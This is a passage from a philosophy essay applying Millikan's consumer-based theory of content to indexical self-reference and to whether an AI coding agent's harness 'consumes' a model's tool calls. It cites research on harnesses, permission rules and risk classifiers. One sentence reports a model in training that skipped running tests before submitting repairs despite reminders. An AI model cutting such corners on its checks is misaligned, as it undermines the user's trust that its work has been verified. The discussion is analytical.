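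Perry treats the self in basic perception and action in much the same way. When someone sees a cup and reaches for it, the eyes that see the cup and the arm that reaches for it belong to one body. The way the body is built guarantees this, so her belief doesn't have to identify the person who sees with the person who reaches. Someone who controls a remote arm while watching it through a camera lacks this guarantee, and may have to find out whether the arm on her screen is the one she is controlling.

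In his 2022 paper, Perry makes the same point with the mug of beer, though without the term "unarticulated constituent". He writes that the contents of basic perceptual states are propositions about what is going on in and around the agent at the time, which is very close to what Millikan says about vision. But he does not answer her arguments in the paper. He mentions her only in a footnote and refers readers to his book for replies to some of his critics.

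In *Revisiting the Essential Indexical*, Perry (2020) blames many of the criticisms on a confusion between opacity and cognitive significance. Opacity concerns whether replacing "I" with a name for the same person can make a true sentence false. Cognitive significance concerns whether the replacement can change what someone learns from the sentence. María de Ponte (2022) writes in *Demystifying the Myth* that Perry's book deals mostly with Cappelen and Dever, but she thinks his replies also apply to Millikan. She calls all three "negationists", who regard the philosophical questions about indexicals as illusions.

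This does not describe Millikan well, since she agrees that these thoughts are essential. Her argument from the bee dance also doesn't depend on what happens when we replace one name with another. Perry therefore leaves this part of her case unanswered, perhaps because he has little reason to disagree with it.

### Three claims about the self

Philosophers who say that action does not require an indexical "I" may have any of three claims in mind:

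- Named self: the representation contains a special term that stands for the agent.
- Unarticulated self: no part of the representation stands for the agent, but whether it is correct or fulfilled depends on the agent.
- Neutral content: the agent is no part of the content at all, so different agents can have representations with exactly the same content.

Millikan's active self-name is a version of the named self. Perry's later work also includes a "self-notion", an idea of oneself distinct from other ideas of the same person. *Perry on Self-Knowledge* explains that a notion is not a self-notion just because it is about the person who has it. For example, Perry's notion of a white-bearded philosopher near 27A may be about Perry without his knowing it. He can accept both self-notions and unarticulated constituents if they belong to different thoughts. Someone may not need a notion of herself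 to reach for a cup, even if she needs one to realize that she is the messy shopper.

David Lewis's theory of belief is an example of neutral content. As de Ponte explains, Lewis held that to have a belief is to ascribe a property to oneself. Suppose a man named Heimson believed that he was Hume. He ascribed to himself the property of being Hume, and so did Hume. Lewis concludes that they believed the same thing, and that Hume was right and Heimson wrong. Perry thinks they were in the same belief state but believed different things, since Heimson's belief was that Heimson is Hume.

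A similar dispute concerns sentences about the weather. *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents* (2005) finds Perry's arguments inconclusive at best, and argues that "It's raining" expresses a location-neutral proposition, although people who hear it typically look for a location.

The bee dance supports the unarticulated self, at least given Millikan's theory of content. In that theory, a representation's truth condition is whatever must be the case for its users to succeed, in the normal way, when it guides them. For the bees in one hive to succeed, there must be nectar at the indicated angle and distance from their own hive, so identical dances in the two hives have different contents. Similarly, Millikan argues that if two chameleons on different branches turn the same brown, each one's color has the function of hiding that chameleon. Someone who rejects her theory could still say that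 the two dances share a neutral content, namely that there is nectar at a certain angle and distance, because nothing in the bees' behavior rules this out.

The analogy between the hive and the self is also imperfect, because the hive is only where the bees' flight begins. The dance doesn't identify the bees that should fly either, but it is for any bee that follows it, whereas an intention is for one person. Vision is a closer example, because it leaves unarticulated the perceiver who is going to act.

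Millikan seems to hold that intentions represent the self without articulating it, rather than that their content is neutral. She does suspect that the self is not routinely "represented at all" in intentions, which could suggest neutral content. But a little later she says only that intentions don't need to represent the self "explicitly", and she describes the way they represent it as inarticulate. Her view that perception represents relations to the perceiver also supports this reading.

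Millikan's main thesis is that function rather than semantics distinguishes the thoughts that make us act. On her view, an intention doesn't need a special component, or a character like that of "I", to move the person who has it. But shortening the thesis to "the force of a thought lies in its use, not its content" could wrongly suggest that the person is missing from the content. Millikan's intention to go to bed controls her body and nobody else's, which is why it makes her go and why it is fulfilled only if she goes. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* she says that there is no content without a mood or attitude, so she could not treat use and content as independent.

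### The log-file command

Millikan's test also works on the command in the log-file case, `rm /app/logs/build-2025.log`. Replacing "2025" with "2026" makes it delete the other file, and replacing "rm" with "ls" makes it list the file instead of deleting it. The leading slash makes the path start from the top folder of the file system rather than the current folder, but no other mark in its place would make it start from the top folder of a different container. A shell command can name another machine, just as an English speaker can say "Anna, close the door", but this one doesn't.

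The three claims lead us to expect different things of it:

| Claim | What we should find | If the harness ran the command in the wrong container |
|---|---|---|
| Named self | A part that stands for the agent | That part would still stand for the original agent |
| Unarticulated self | No such part, but success depends on this agent and its container | The command would fail, even if it deleted a file with the right name |
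| Neutral content | No such part, and the same content in every container | The command would succeed, and only the harness would have made a mistake |

No part of the command itself stands for the agent, so the idea of a named self doesn't apply to it. Someone could still argue that the model had an inner term for the agent when it wrote the command, and the text alone isn't enough to tell whether it did.

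The other two claims predict the same text and the same deletions, and differ only on what counts as an error. If the agent deleted a user's file from the wrong container, she would probably say that it had not done what the command was for. Her judgment favors the unarticulated self, but she may be thinking more of her original request than of the command.

The success of the command depends on the container, much as the success of the dance depends on the hive, but it is less clear that it depends on who deletes the file. If a cleanup script had deleted the file a second earlier, "rm" would have reported an error, but the folder would be just as the user wanted it. Fulfilling a human intention usually does depend on who acts. If a person intends to close a door and the wind blows it shut, she hasn't done what she intended. So the command may have its container as an unarticulated constituent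 without having the agent as one. The deletion could still be the agent's own, because its model wrote the command and its harness passed it on for execution.

Like the hen's call, the command also directs an action, in this case a deletion, and can only do its job if the file is there. But the agent wrote the command after receiving a listing of the existing files and a request that set the goal. This looks more like the practical inference that pushmi-pullyu signals don't require. In that respect, the command is closer to an intention that someone forms after thinking about what to do. Both comparisons assume that the systems that write and execute the command have functions in Millikan's sense.

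## What makes one system the consumer of another's representations

In Millikan's theory, what a thing is supposed to do depends on its history. She developed the theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), "Biosemantics" (1989) and a book of essays (1993). *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* summarizes it and ties proper functions, such as that of the hen's call, to the continued reproduction of a type of thing. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because animals whose hearts pumped blood survived and had offspring with hearts. A damaged heart that can't pump still has this function but fails to perform it. Millikan treats misrepresentation as the same general kind of failure, so her theory of content starts from the functions of the systems that make and use representations.

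### Alarm calls

Vervet monkeys in Kenya have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When they hear the leopard call they run into the trees, when they hear the eagle call they look up, and when they hear the snake call they look down. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, uses these calls to explain two of Millikan's terms. The monkey that calls is the producer, and a monkey that hears the call and responds is a consumer.

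Eagles cause the eagle call, but a low-flying airplane or a fast-moving cloud may cause it too, so we can't say that the call represents eagles just because eagles cause it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) illustrates it with a brain state that usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but that a horse in bad light might also set off. If causes alone fixed content, we couldn't say that the person had mistaken a horse for a dog, because the state might just as well represent dogs and badly lit horses alike.

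Millikan looks at the consumer instead. Papineau puts the idea in a general form:

- The consumer responds to a sign R with behavior B.
- The consumer's function is to achieve an end E.
- B leads to E if condition C holds.
- So R represents C, and the producer's function is to make R when C holds.

When a vervet monkey hears another vervet give the alarm call for eagles, it looks up (B). This helps it survive (E) if there is an eagle nearby (C), but not if there is only a cloud. The call therefore represents an eagle, whatever caused it.

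This would be so even if most calls were false alarms. Papineau imagines vervets that call on the slightest pretext because looking up needlessly does far less harm than missing an eagle, though he doesn't claim that real vervets do this. Most of their calls would be responses to clouds and airplanes. But the monkeys would gain nothing from those calls, so only the calls about real eagles would explain why vervets still call.

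A false representation can also lead to success by luck. In another of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off toward a stream that it believes has water. The stream has dried up, but the monkey finds a pool on the way and drinks from that. Its belief about the stream did not perform its function, even though the monkey got water. This is why Millikan's conditions concern how a consumer succeeds in the normal way, the way that explains why such consumers exist.

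Papineau's scheme is for descriptive signs, such as Millikan's belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The belief can help her stay dry, or help her infer whether Susan returned the umbrella, only if there is one in the closet. A directive sign has the function of guiding its consumers to bring about what it represents. Millikan thinks the vervet calls are probably both descriptive and directive, like the hen's food call. The eagle call would then describe an eagle as nearby and direct the hearer to look up.

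The calls and the responses also explain each other's persistence. Vervets would not have kept calling if other monkeys had never responded usefully, and those monkeys would not have kept looking up if the calls had never coincided with eagles. Genes or learning can preserve this kind of fit. In Millikan's account of language, speakers repeat words because of how hearers respond, and hearers keep responding the same way because they benefit often enough.

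A safari guide can also use a vervet's leopard call to find a leopard for tourists, but his response doesn't help explain why vervets make the call. He gets information from it, but he isn't the consumer that determines what it represents.

Producers and consumers can be parts of one animal. Papineau suggests that vervets' visual systems also produce three kinds of brain state, which their motor systems consume. On his view, these states represent leopards, eagles and snakes for the same reason that the calls do. The motor system interprets a state only in the sense that it acts appropriately, so it doesn't have to form a further thought about what the state means. This helps explain how our thoughts can have content even though, as Millikan argues, we don't have to work out what they refer to, as we would with a postcard.

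A sign can have a function even if it has never occurred before. If a chameleon turns a shade that no chameleon has ever been, the shade still has the function of hiding it, because that is what the color-changing mechanism is for. Millikan applies the same reasoning to someone's desire to climb Mount Everest backward. Most sentences are also new, although their words and grammar are not. Similarly, if a system writes a different command each time, those commands could still have functions, provided that the mechanism that writes them has one.

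In her essay on indexicals, Millikan writes more simply of a thought's function and its psychological role. Calling her view of self-thought a "consumer-side account" connects that essay to this wider theory. On this reading, an active self-name is special because of the systems that use it to move the thinker's body. Millikan comes close to making the connection herself when she brings pushmi-pullyu representations into the essay's expanded version.

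### Functions from design and from training

Programs and language models could have functions even though they did not evolve as monkeys did. People can give an artefact a function by making it for a purpose. The first corkscrew was for pulling corks before anyone had copied it, and if it broke the first cork, it failed to perform its function. Millikan's theory allows functions of this kind, since she holds that a speaker's intention can give an utterance a function beyond those of its words. The speaker's function and the words' functions can conflict, as when someone lies. Once people made more corkscrews because the earlier ones had worked, corkscrews also had a historical function.

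This seems to be enough for an ordinary program, because programmers write each part for a purpose and copy the parts that work. A trained network is harder to account for, because engineers choose its architecture and training task but not what each of its internal states will do. During training, the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to make the actual token more probable. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that this is a form of selection, because it gives stable roles to the internal states that help the network succeed.

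Training does not fit Millikan's definition exactly. She ties functions to reproduction, whereas training repeatedly changes a single network rather than making more copies of good networks and fewer of bad ones. This is more like an animal's learning than like evolution. But teleosemantic theories need not require evolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, their proponents usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection or some similar process selected it for.

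Landau and Keren recommend the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which functions can also come from learning, design and stabilization if a system's internal states reliably guide it to success. They also stress that what a state represents depends on which later parts of the system use it and what they do with it. Finding that a state in a network correlates with a fact about the world is therefore not enough to show that the state represents that fact. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations.

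### Whether language models represent words or the world

If training does give internal states functions, it is still not obvious what those states represent. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a consumer-based version of the theory to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses in place of words. His test case is Word2Vec, a system that Tomáš Mikolov described in 2013 and that is much simpler than a current language model. Word2Vec gives each word an embedding based on the words that occur near it in a large collection of text.

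Mallory argues that embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations and that their descriptive contents are facts about the contexts in which words appear. The embedding of "dog" would therefore represent something closer to the fact that "dog" often occurs near "bark" and "leash" than to dogs themselves. He also argues that embeddings meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representation, because transforming one embedding into another corresponds to a transformation of what they represent. In the bee dance, a simpler example, a bee that turns her run by ten degrees represents a direction ten degrees from the previous one.

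Papineau's scheme seems to give the same result. One part of Word2Vec uses a word's embedding to predict the words around it, and it succeeds if the word occurs in those contexts. It would succeed equally well with "dog" if dogs did not exist, as long as people wrote about them as they do now, and it handles "unicorn" the same way.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think larger models can do more than this. They want to know whether a model's states can refer to things in the world without depending on human interpreters, a relation they call referential grounding. The published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), requires a grounded state to have a suitable causal and informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, considers the problem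 unsolved but agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters.

They think the first requirement is the easier one. Language models learn about the world through text that people wrote, but most people have never been near enriched uranium either and can still think and talk about it.

The second requirement is harder to meet, because a language model's immediate function is to predict tokens, and it can succeed or fail at this without regard to anything outside text. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that further training can give it other functions. In their simplified example, human judges compare pairs of answers and choose between them only on truthfulness. Training then makes the preferred answers more probable. Internal states that help the model answer truthfully acquire their role because they carry information about the facts. The model's mistakes now count as mistakes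 about the world, not just as bad predictions of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training a model to follow instructions could have a similar effect, since doing what someone asks often depends on how things are outside the text.

More tentatively, they argue that prediction alone might sometimes be enough. A network that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the board, and experiments on such networks suggest that these states affect the predicted moves. This is plausible because the rules determine which moves are legal in each position, so a network can hardly predict them reliably without tracking the position. Ordinary text is less constrained. A network has to predict people's false statements as well as true ones, so it needs to know what people write about a subject more than it needs to know the facts.

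*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) raises a different problem for the argument from further training. Grindrod points out that such training is a relatively small part of how language models are made and isn't the reason they are so impressive. He finds it odd that this training should determine whether a system's states are about something.

It is odd, but a historical theory of function seems to allow it. In such a theory, a state's function depends on what training selected it for, not on how much the training improved the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière say elsewhere that even a brief period of learning would begin to establish the relevant functions. Grindrod's premise is also weaker than it was in 2024. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that this further training, called fine-tuning, has become increasingly central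 to what the models can do.

The most direct challenge comes from *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It argues that current language models face serious, neglected difficulties in meeting the selection requirement. Before fine-tuning, their internal states represent statistics about which words occur together, a conclusion close to Mallory's. Fine-tuning then redirects those states toward the beliefs people express in texts and in their ratings of the model's answers, not toward the world itself.

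The simplified example of the judges shows where the two papers conflict. Judges can only prefer answers they believe to be true, so if they all share a false belief, training will make the model repeat it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that the model misrepresents the world, because its function was to track the facts. Their critics could say that it correctly represents what people believe. As long as the judges are right, their beliefs match the facts, so either could explain why training kept the internal states it did.

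A consumer-based theory suggests approaching this dispute another way, by asking who uses the answers. If the judges are the consumers and only want to see their own opinions, an answer only needs to match those opinions. But someone who asks where the nearest open pharmacy is can't get her medicine unless the answer is true. If people like her are the consumers, the answer represents where the pharmacy is. This doesn't settle what the states inside the model represent, because those states have their own consumers in later parts of the network. The challenge is also weaker when training rewards something that a computer can check, such as whether a program that the model wrote runs correctly. People still choose what to check, but the reward doesn't depend on a judge's belief about the result.

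*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can understand matters concerning the world without having states directed at the world. If the same is true of action, a model whose states represent only facts about text might still write commands that do what a user wants.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire functions from the text it is given, without any change to its connections. They cite an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a model a few examples matching color words with points in a system of color coordinates, so that it could learn to place a color such as cyan. Whether its answer is right depends on what the color is like. Millikan's chameleon shows how a state might acquire a function so quickly. A particular shade of skin gets its function from the branch the chameleon is sitting on. Similarly, if training gave the model the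 function of carrying out the task set by its input, a particular state could get its function from a particular input.

### Functions without a history

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, rejects the idea that a model's training history determines what it represents. The paper replaces etiological functions, which a thing has because of its causal history, with what it calls deployment functions. An AI system's deployment functions are whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering factual questions is its function, even if it was trained only to predict the next token.

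A part of the system gets its function from what it contributes to the whole. One objection is that engineers don't know what the parts of a trained network do, and so can't intend them to do it. The paper answers with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans didn't know about these structures, but they wanted the concrete to last in seawater, and the minerals had the function of forming the structures because the structures made it last. Similarly, a part of a network could have the function of carrying some information even if no one knew it did. If it failed to carry the information when the system needed it, it would malfunction, which is how the account explains misrepresentation.

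The main argument for deployment functions is practical. Researchers who study the insides of AI models usually want to predict failures and improve performance on the tasks people now use the models for. When an internal state's role in those tasks differs from the role training gave it, its present role seems more relevant to that work.

A thought experiment from Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrates the disagreement. They adapt Donald Davidson's story of a lightning bolt that strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a man. In their version, an untrained language model has randomly set connection strengths that happen to exactly match those of a trained model. Its outputs would be just as useful, but they hold that its internal states would represent nothing, because no history of selection makes some of its outputs correct and others incorrect. If functions come from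 deployment instead, those states could acquire functions as soon as someone used the model to answer questions.

Nobody will ever encounter such a model, but a similar disagreement could arise whenever people give an ordinary model a job that its training did not prepare it for. The historical view implies that the model may lack the relevant function at first, however well it does the job. The deployment view has a different difficulty, because one model can have many users. If one company uses a model to write honest product descriptions and another uses it to write fake reviews, the same internal state might be working properly in one case and malfunctioning in the other. Defenders of deployment functions could accept this, since tools often have different functions for different people. But it makes the content of a model's states depend on human purposes, unlike the content of a vervet's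 brain states.

The two views can both be true of an agent made of several parts. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what bears content when a model works with tools, memory and other programs, and suggest that different components might acquire content through different histories, functions and roles. They warn that attaching a language model to a robot doesn't give the model new powers of reference just because another subsystem moves through the world.

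By the same reasoning, attaching a model to a program that executes commands would not by itself change what the model's internal states represent. But the commands pass from one system to another, as a vervet's call does. In Millikan's theory, what they represent depends on the receiving system and on whether it is a consumer.

### Conditions for a consumer

These conditions apply to any candidate, whether it is a monkey, a part of a brain or a program:

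1. The candidate has a function that it can fail to perform. Depending on the account, the function may come from natural selection, training, a designer's purpose or the use that people now make of the candidate.
2. The sign guides the candidate in performing this function, so that a relevant difference in the sign makes a difference to what the candidate does.
3. The producer and the candidate fit each other because of a shared history of selection, learning or design. The producer makes signs of this form partly because the candidate responds to them as it does, and the candidate responds as it does partly because the producer makes such signs.
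4. If the sign is descriptive, some condition has to hold in order for the candidate, guided by the sign, to perform its function in the normal way and not by luck.
5. If the sign is directive, its function is to guide the candidate to bring about what the sign represents.

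## Whether the harness is the consumer of the model's tool calls

If the harness is a consumer in Millikan's sense, what she says about intentions may also be true of tool calls. The argument would go like this:

1. A representation guides its owner's actions because of the way the owner's systems consume it.
2. A consumer that serves only one agent can work with representations that contain no sign for that agent.
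3. The harness is the consumer of the model's tool calls.
4. The harness serves only one agent.
5. So a tool call can guide that agent's actions without representing the agent.
6. So the state of the model that produced the call need not represent the agent either.

The first two premises come from Millikan, although she states the second only for intentions. The third and fourth are claims about software. Step 5 follows if all four premises are true, but step 6 needs further support.

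### When a consumer needs a name

On the first premise, a representation can contain a sign for its owner, but the sign would get its power from how the consumer uses it. Suppose an engineer rewrote the harness to run only calls labeled "A7", then trained the model to add the label. "A7" would work much like an active self-name, because without it the harness would not move the file. But any other label would have worked as well, and "A7" would do nothing in a harness that ignored it.

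The second premise generalizes Millikan's point in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* that her intentions need no term for her because they guide only her. A name is useful to a consumer only if the consumer has to tell several candidates apart. A shared office printer may need a name on each job so that the pages reach the right person, but a printer with one user does not.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the coding agent's harness adds its own instructions to the conversation, and that one of these can lead the model to put a "Co-Authored-By" line in a commit, which is a saved set of changes to a project. The command that saves the changes may then contain a name for the agent. The name doesn't affect whether the harness runs the command. It is there for people who later read the project's history, where changes by many authors appear together. So one command can have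 two consumers, the harness and these readers, and only the readers use the name.

### From the tool call to the deleted file

To test the third premise, we need to look more closely at what a harness does with a call. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, divide its work into three operations. It encodes the state of the task as a text for the model, decodes the model's response into an action, and executes the action. Different responses can decode to the same action, so the probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that would produce it:

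- probability of action a in state s = sum of π(y | c(s)) over every response y for which d(y; s) = a

Here c(s) is the text that the harness makes from the state, π(y | c(s)) is the probability that the model responds to this text with y, and d is the decoding rule. The model contributes only π. With a different c or d, the same model might be much less likely to delete a file.

In the log-file case, decoding starts when the harness finds a "tool_use" block. This separates issuing a command from mentioning one. If the model had written "I could run rm /app/logs/build-2025.log" in an ordinary message, nothing would have happened to the file. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on training a coding model, reports that models sometimes mistakenly put a tool call in the field meant for their reasoning, where the harness may not be able to parse and execute it.

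The harness then validates the call. If an argument is missing or wrong, the tool doesn't run and the model gets an error message.

A valid call still needs permission. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks a call against the developer's rules and the current permission mode in a fixed order. In "plan" mode, for example, the model can look around a project, but the harness never automatically approves file edits. Developers can also install hooks that can block or change a call before it runs, so the harness may run a different command from the one the model wrote.

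The harness can run several calls at once if they only read files, but it runs calls that might change something one at a time so that they don't conflict. The shell interprets "rm", so strictly speaking the consumer of this call is the harness together with the shell process it controls.

Finally, the harness returns the result, so the model can correct a failed command, much as someone who misses a door handle sees that she has missed and reaches again.

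The command specifies the operation and the file, but a deletion also depends on several things that the command leaves out. The harness supplies them, usually by taking them over from the person who started it:

| Left out of the command | How the harness supplies it | What it does in the log-file case |
|---|---|---|
| Directory | The session starts in the user's current folder | Nothing, because the full path starts from the top folder. The command `rm build-2025.log` would depend on it |
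| User account | The shell runs under a particular account | Determines whether the operating system allows the deletion |
| Credentials | Commands can use keys and passwords that are available to the account | Nothing, because the file is local. Uploading code to a private server would require them |
| Machine | The shell runs in a particular container or on a particular computer | Determines which file the path picks out |

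Millikan notes that people need to take account of their distance from things only because of the powers they happen to have. Someone who could move objects by telekinesis might not need to. A shell command doesn't act on a file from a physical location, so distance is irrelevant to it. The relevant relations are those in the table, especially whether the account has permission to change the folder. But the harness provides an account whether or not the model keeps track of which one.

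If we treat the tool call as a directive, the harness meets most of the conditions for being its consumer. Engineers wrote it to carry out permitted calls, so it has a function that it can fail to perform. In an audit of early training runs for KAT-Coder-V2, about 16 percent of the runs contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox (the isolated environment where commands run) rather than the model. A single fault could leave about forty later steps with empty results. The engineers at first blamed their learning algorithm. To find the real cause, they had to distinguish bad commands from good ones that the software had failed to carry out properly.

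The call also guides the harness. As the example of the two log files showed, changing one part of the command changes which file the harness deletes. The call's function is to cause the deletion it specifies, at least if the model writes such calls because harnesses carry them out. Whether it does depends on how the model learned to write them.

The fourth premise is roughly true of a typical session. Claude Code sessions are independent of each other, and each is tied to a directory. Thousands of people may run copies of the same program, but this is no more of a problem than human motor systems all being of one kind, because each running copy serves its own session.

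Subagents complicate this. The main agent can start them to do parts of a task, and Anthropic says that each works in its own context window, separate from the main conversation. One running harness must then handle calls from several conversations and return each result to the right one. It can track where each call came from, so the call still doesn't need to include that information. If subagents count as separate agents, the fourth premise is false of the whole program but may be true of each loop it runs.

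### How well the two fit

A consumer and a producer must also have come to fit each other through a shared history. Some fit is unavoidable, since a harness can only run calls in a format it was built to parse, and a model must have learned to write that format. Research from 2026 suggests that the fit often goes well beyond a shared format.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its model Composer 2 in the same harness that its customers use, with equivalent tools. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), training rewarded correct, concise code and penalized poor tool use, such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. The code the model produced depended on what the harness did with its calls, so training made certain calls more probable partly because of how the harness had responded to them. This is close to Millikan's explanation of why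 an animal's signal persists.

Mu and his co-authors measured how specific such learning can be. They further trained copies of a small model on simple web tasks, each copy under one of six harnesses, and then tested every copy under all six. Under each harness, the copy trained under it came closest to the best possible choices. They also changed how one harness presented its tasks without changing which actions were best. Reversing the order of the fields in the model's input reduced its success rate from 85.0 to 19.2 percent.

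That result concerns what the model reads. Another of the researchers' changes is more relevant to how the harness consumes the model's output. The model chose each action by writing a short code, and the researchers reassigned the codes. The prompt listed the new ones, but success still fell to between 57.1 and 68.2 percent, depending on the reassignment. The model had apparently learned which code to write partly from what the harness previously did with it.

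A model can also learn to write calls that have no consumer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was trained on records from a harness with more tools than the one it later ran in. The model kept calling the missing tools until it ran out of turns, and its success rate on a set of chemistry problems was 12 percent, the same as before training. On Millikan's view, those calls could still have a function, just as a hen's food call has one when no chicks hear it.

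The harness can adapt to the model too. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to repair code while a second model studied its attempts and proposed changes to the harness. At one point the first model began submitting repairs without running tests, even though it had a testing tool and received reminders. The second model changed the tool for preparing a submission so that it ran the related tests automatically.

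Removing the new tools and hooks after training lowered the agent's score by up to 7.7 percentage points. This is weak evidence that they fit this model in particular, since good tools might help almost any model. A better comparison is with a harness that went through the same search before training began. The agent with that harness scored 2.4 to 4.3 points lower on the three sets of test problems, which suggests that the changes worked best when they were fitted to the model's current habits. Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, found that when they simply alternated between training the model and training the harness, the two became progressively less compatible.

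ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports the largest recent gap between two harnesses. On a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the model's best score was 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. This gap is limited evidence about consumption, because such scores reflect context management as well as execution, and ARC Prize describes the difference between these two harnesses in terms of context. The first carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The second preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

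Some fit may still be involved. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI says it trains its models to work this way. But a model without such training might also do better at a game if it could remember what it had been thinking.

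Many developers now try to make their models less dependent on one harness. KAT-Coder's developers warn that a model trained in a single harness tends to learn how to solve tasks under that harness's conventions. They also warn that many more of its tool calls fail to parse when the call format changes. They trained their model in several harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar approach with many small harnesses that share a minimal loop, and *HarnessBandit* (2026) studies how to divide training among harnesses.

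A model trained this way can work with any of a family of harnesses, just as an English speaker can talk to English speakers she has never met. Millikan's theory requires no closer fit, because it explains the functions of words by how hearers in general respond. But this flexibility also makes a tool call seem less like an intention, which only one's own body can carry out, and more like a sentence in a public language.

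### A parser understands nothing

One might object that a harness only matches strings. It would run "rm" on the only copy of someone's thesis just as it would on an old log, and it doesn't understand what either file is. If consuming a representation requires understanding its content, then the harness does not consume the model's tool calls.

Millikan doesn't require a consumer to understand the representations it uses. A bee that follows a dance doesn't need to understand angles, and a motor system only has to produce the right movement. If she required understanding, she would also have to explain how the consumer's own thoughts get their content, and adding another consumer that understood those thoughts would not help.

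The objection does show how little content the harness can give a call. Suppose the model had mixed up the two logs and written "2026" instead of "2025". The harness would have performed its function perfectly by deleting the wrong file. Judged by that function alone, the call correctly directs the deletion of build-2026.log, and we can find the mistake only by looking at the user's request. Similarly, if someone intends to press the wrong button, her hand is not at fault for pressing it. But the argument needs the harness only to carry out the call for one agent without using a sign for that agent, not to supply all of the call's content.

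Some harnesses also do more than match strings. In Claude Code's "auto" mode, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the ones that seem risky. But this does little to answer the objection, because the classifier only decides whether a command runs, and the part that carries it out is as simple as before.

### An order or an intention

The objection that the harness is a second party is harder to answer. Anthropic's documentation describes the model as requesting tool calls, which the harness may deny by returning a rejection message. When we intend to move our arms, we get no such message back. Perhaps a tool call is an order, written in a public language, to a separate system.

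Millikan's example of a note that reads "Close the door, please" fits this reading. The note doesn't name its recipient. If a tool call is like the note, the harness is the unnamed recipient and the model is the writer, and the call needs no sign for either. Similarly, a taxi driver can follow a passenger's instruction to go "left at the lights" even though it names neither of them.

If the harness is the consumer of the model's tool calls, it carries them out much as a driver turns the wheel when a passenger gives directions. The model can then get a file deleted without representing itself, but the deletion is not its own action in the way that raising an arm is a person's. Step 5 would be true only in a weaker form.

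Several facts support this reading. People can read tool calls, and many models write them in similar formats. A Claude Code user can even switch models during a session, so that the same harness then carries out a different network's calls, whereas a motor system never switches to a new brain.

The main difficulty is that a person who receives an order must form an intention to carry it out, and may decide not to. Once a call has permission, the part of the harness that executes it has no decision to make and no plans of its own to fit the call into. Even the military order in Millikan's example must first give its hearer an intention, whereas a tool call produces the action directly. In that respect a tool call functions as an intention, though it has the form of an order.

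When a harness refuses a tool call, it follows rules that a user or developer wrote, often to protect themselves against the model's mistakes. People also stop themselves from carrying out their intentions, but for their own reasons. So it may be a mistake to treat the harness as a single thing, since the part that executes calls is like a motor system and the part that checks permissions is more like a supervisor.

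### Where the agent ends

Whether a tool call passes between two parties or between two parts of one depends on what we count as the agent, and engineers disagree about that. Van Duijn and colleagues count the model and the harness together as the agent, and Tang and colleagues represent the finished agent as a pair, the trained model and its final harness. *CHART* (2026) points out that nobody deploys an agent as "bare weights", meaning only the strengths of a network's connections. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) goes further and counts the model as one component of the harness. Anthropic, on the other hand, writes that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it", and its guide to the product uses "Claude decides" for what the model does.

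The research on training shows that models and harnesses often fit each other, but this cannot settle whether they are parts of the same system. Millikan's theory requires this fit between any producer and consumer, even when they are separate animals, such as a vervet that calls and another that listens.

A more promising test is to ask what each part is for. The executing part of a harness has almost no function except to carry out the calls of the model it is connected to. The checking part is there to protect the user, and it does this best when it doesn't simply approve whatever the model requests. On this test, the agent would consist of the model and the executing part of the harness, while the permission rules would belong to the people who supervise it. The whole agent works for the user, but that doesn't make its parts the user's, just as a sheepdog's legs are its own even though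 it works for a shepherd.

If this is the right boundary, the tool call stays inside the agent, and step 5 holds in full. The call can direct this agent's deletion without representing the agent, because the executing part carries out the calls it receives and serves only this agent.

If the agent is the model alone, the call is a message to something outside it, and we are left with the weaker form of step 5. The model itself would only produce text. Repeating the argument inside the network, where later layers use the states of earlier ones to choose the next token and serve no other network, would show at most that a model can write without representing itself, not that it can delete a file.

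Where to draw the agent's boundary is partly a matter of convenience. Someone who wants to know why a model picked one file over another has good reason to consider the model alone. But the idea that an agent must represent itself in order to act concerns actions that change the world, and for those the better unit seems to be the model together with the part that executes its tool calls.

### What the model may still represent

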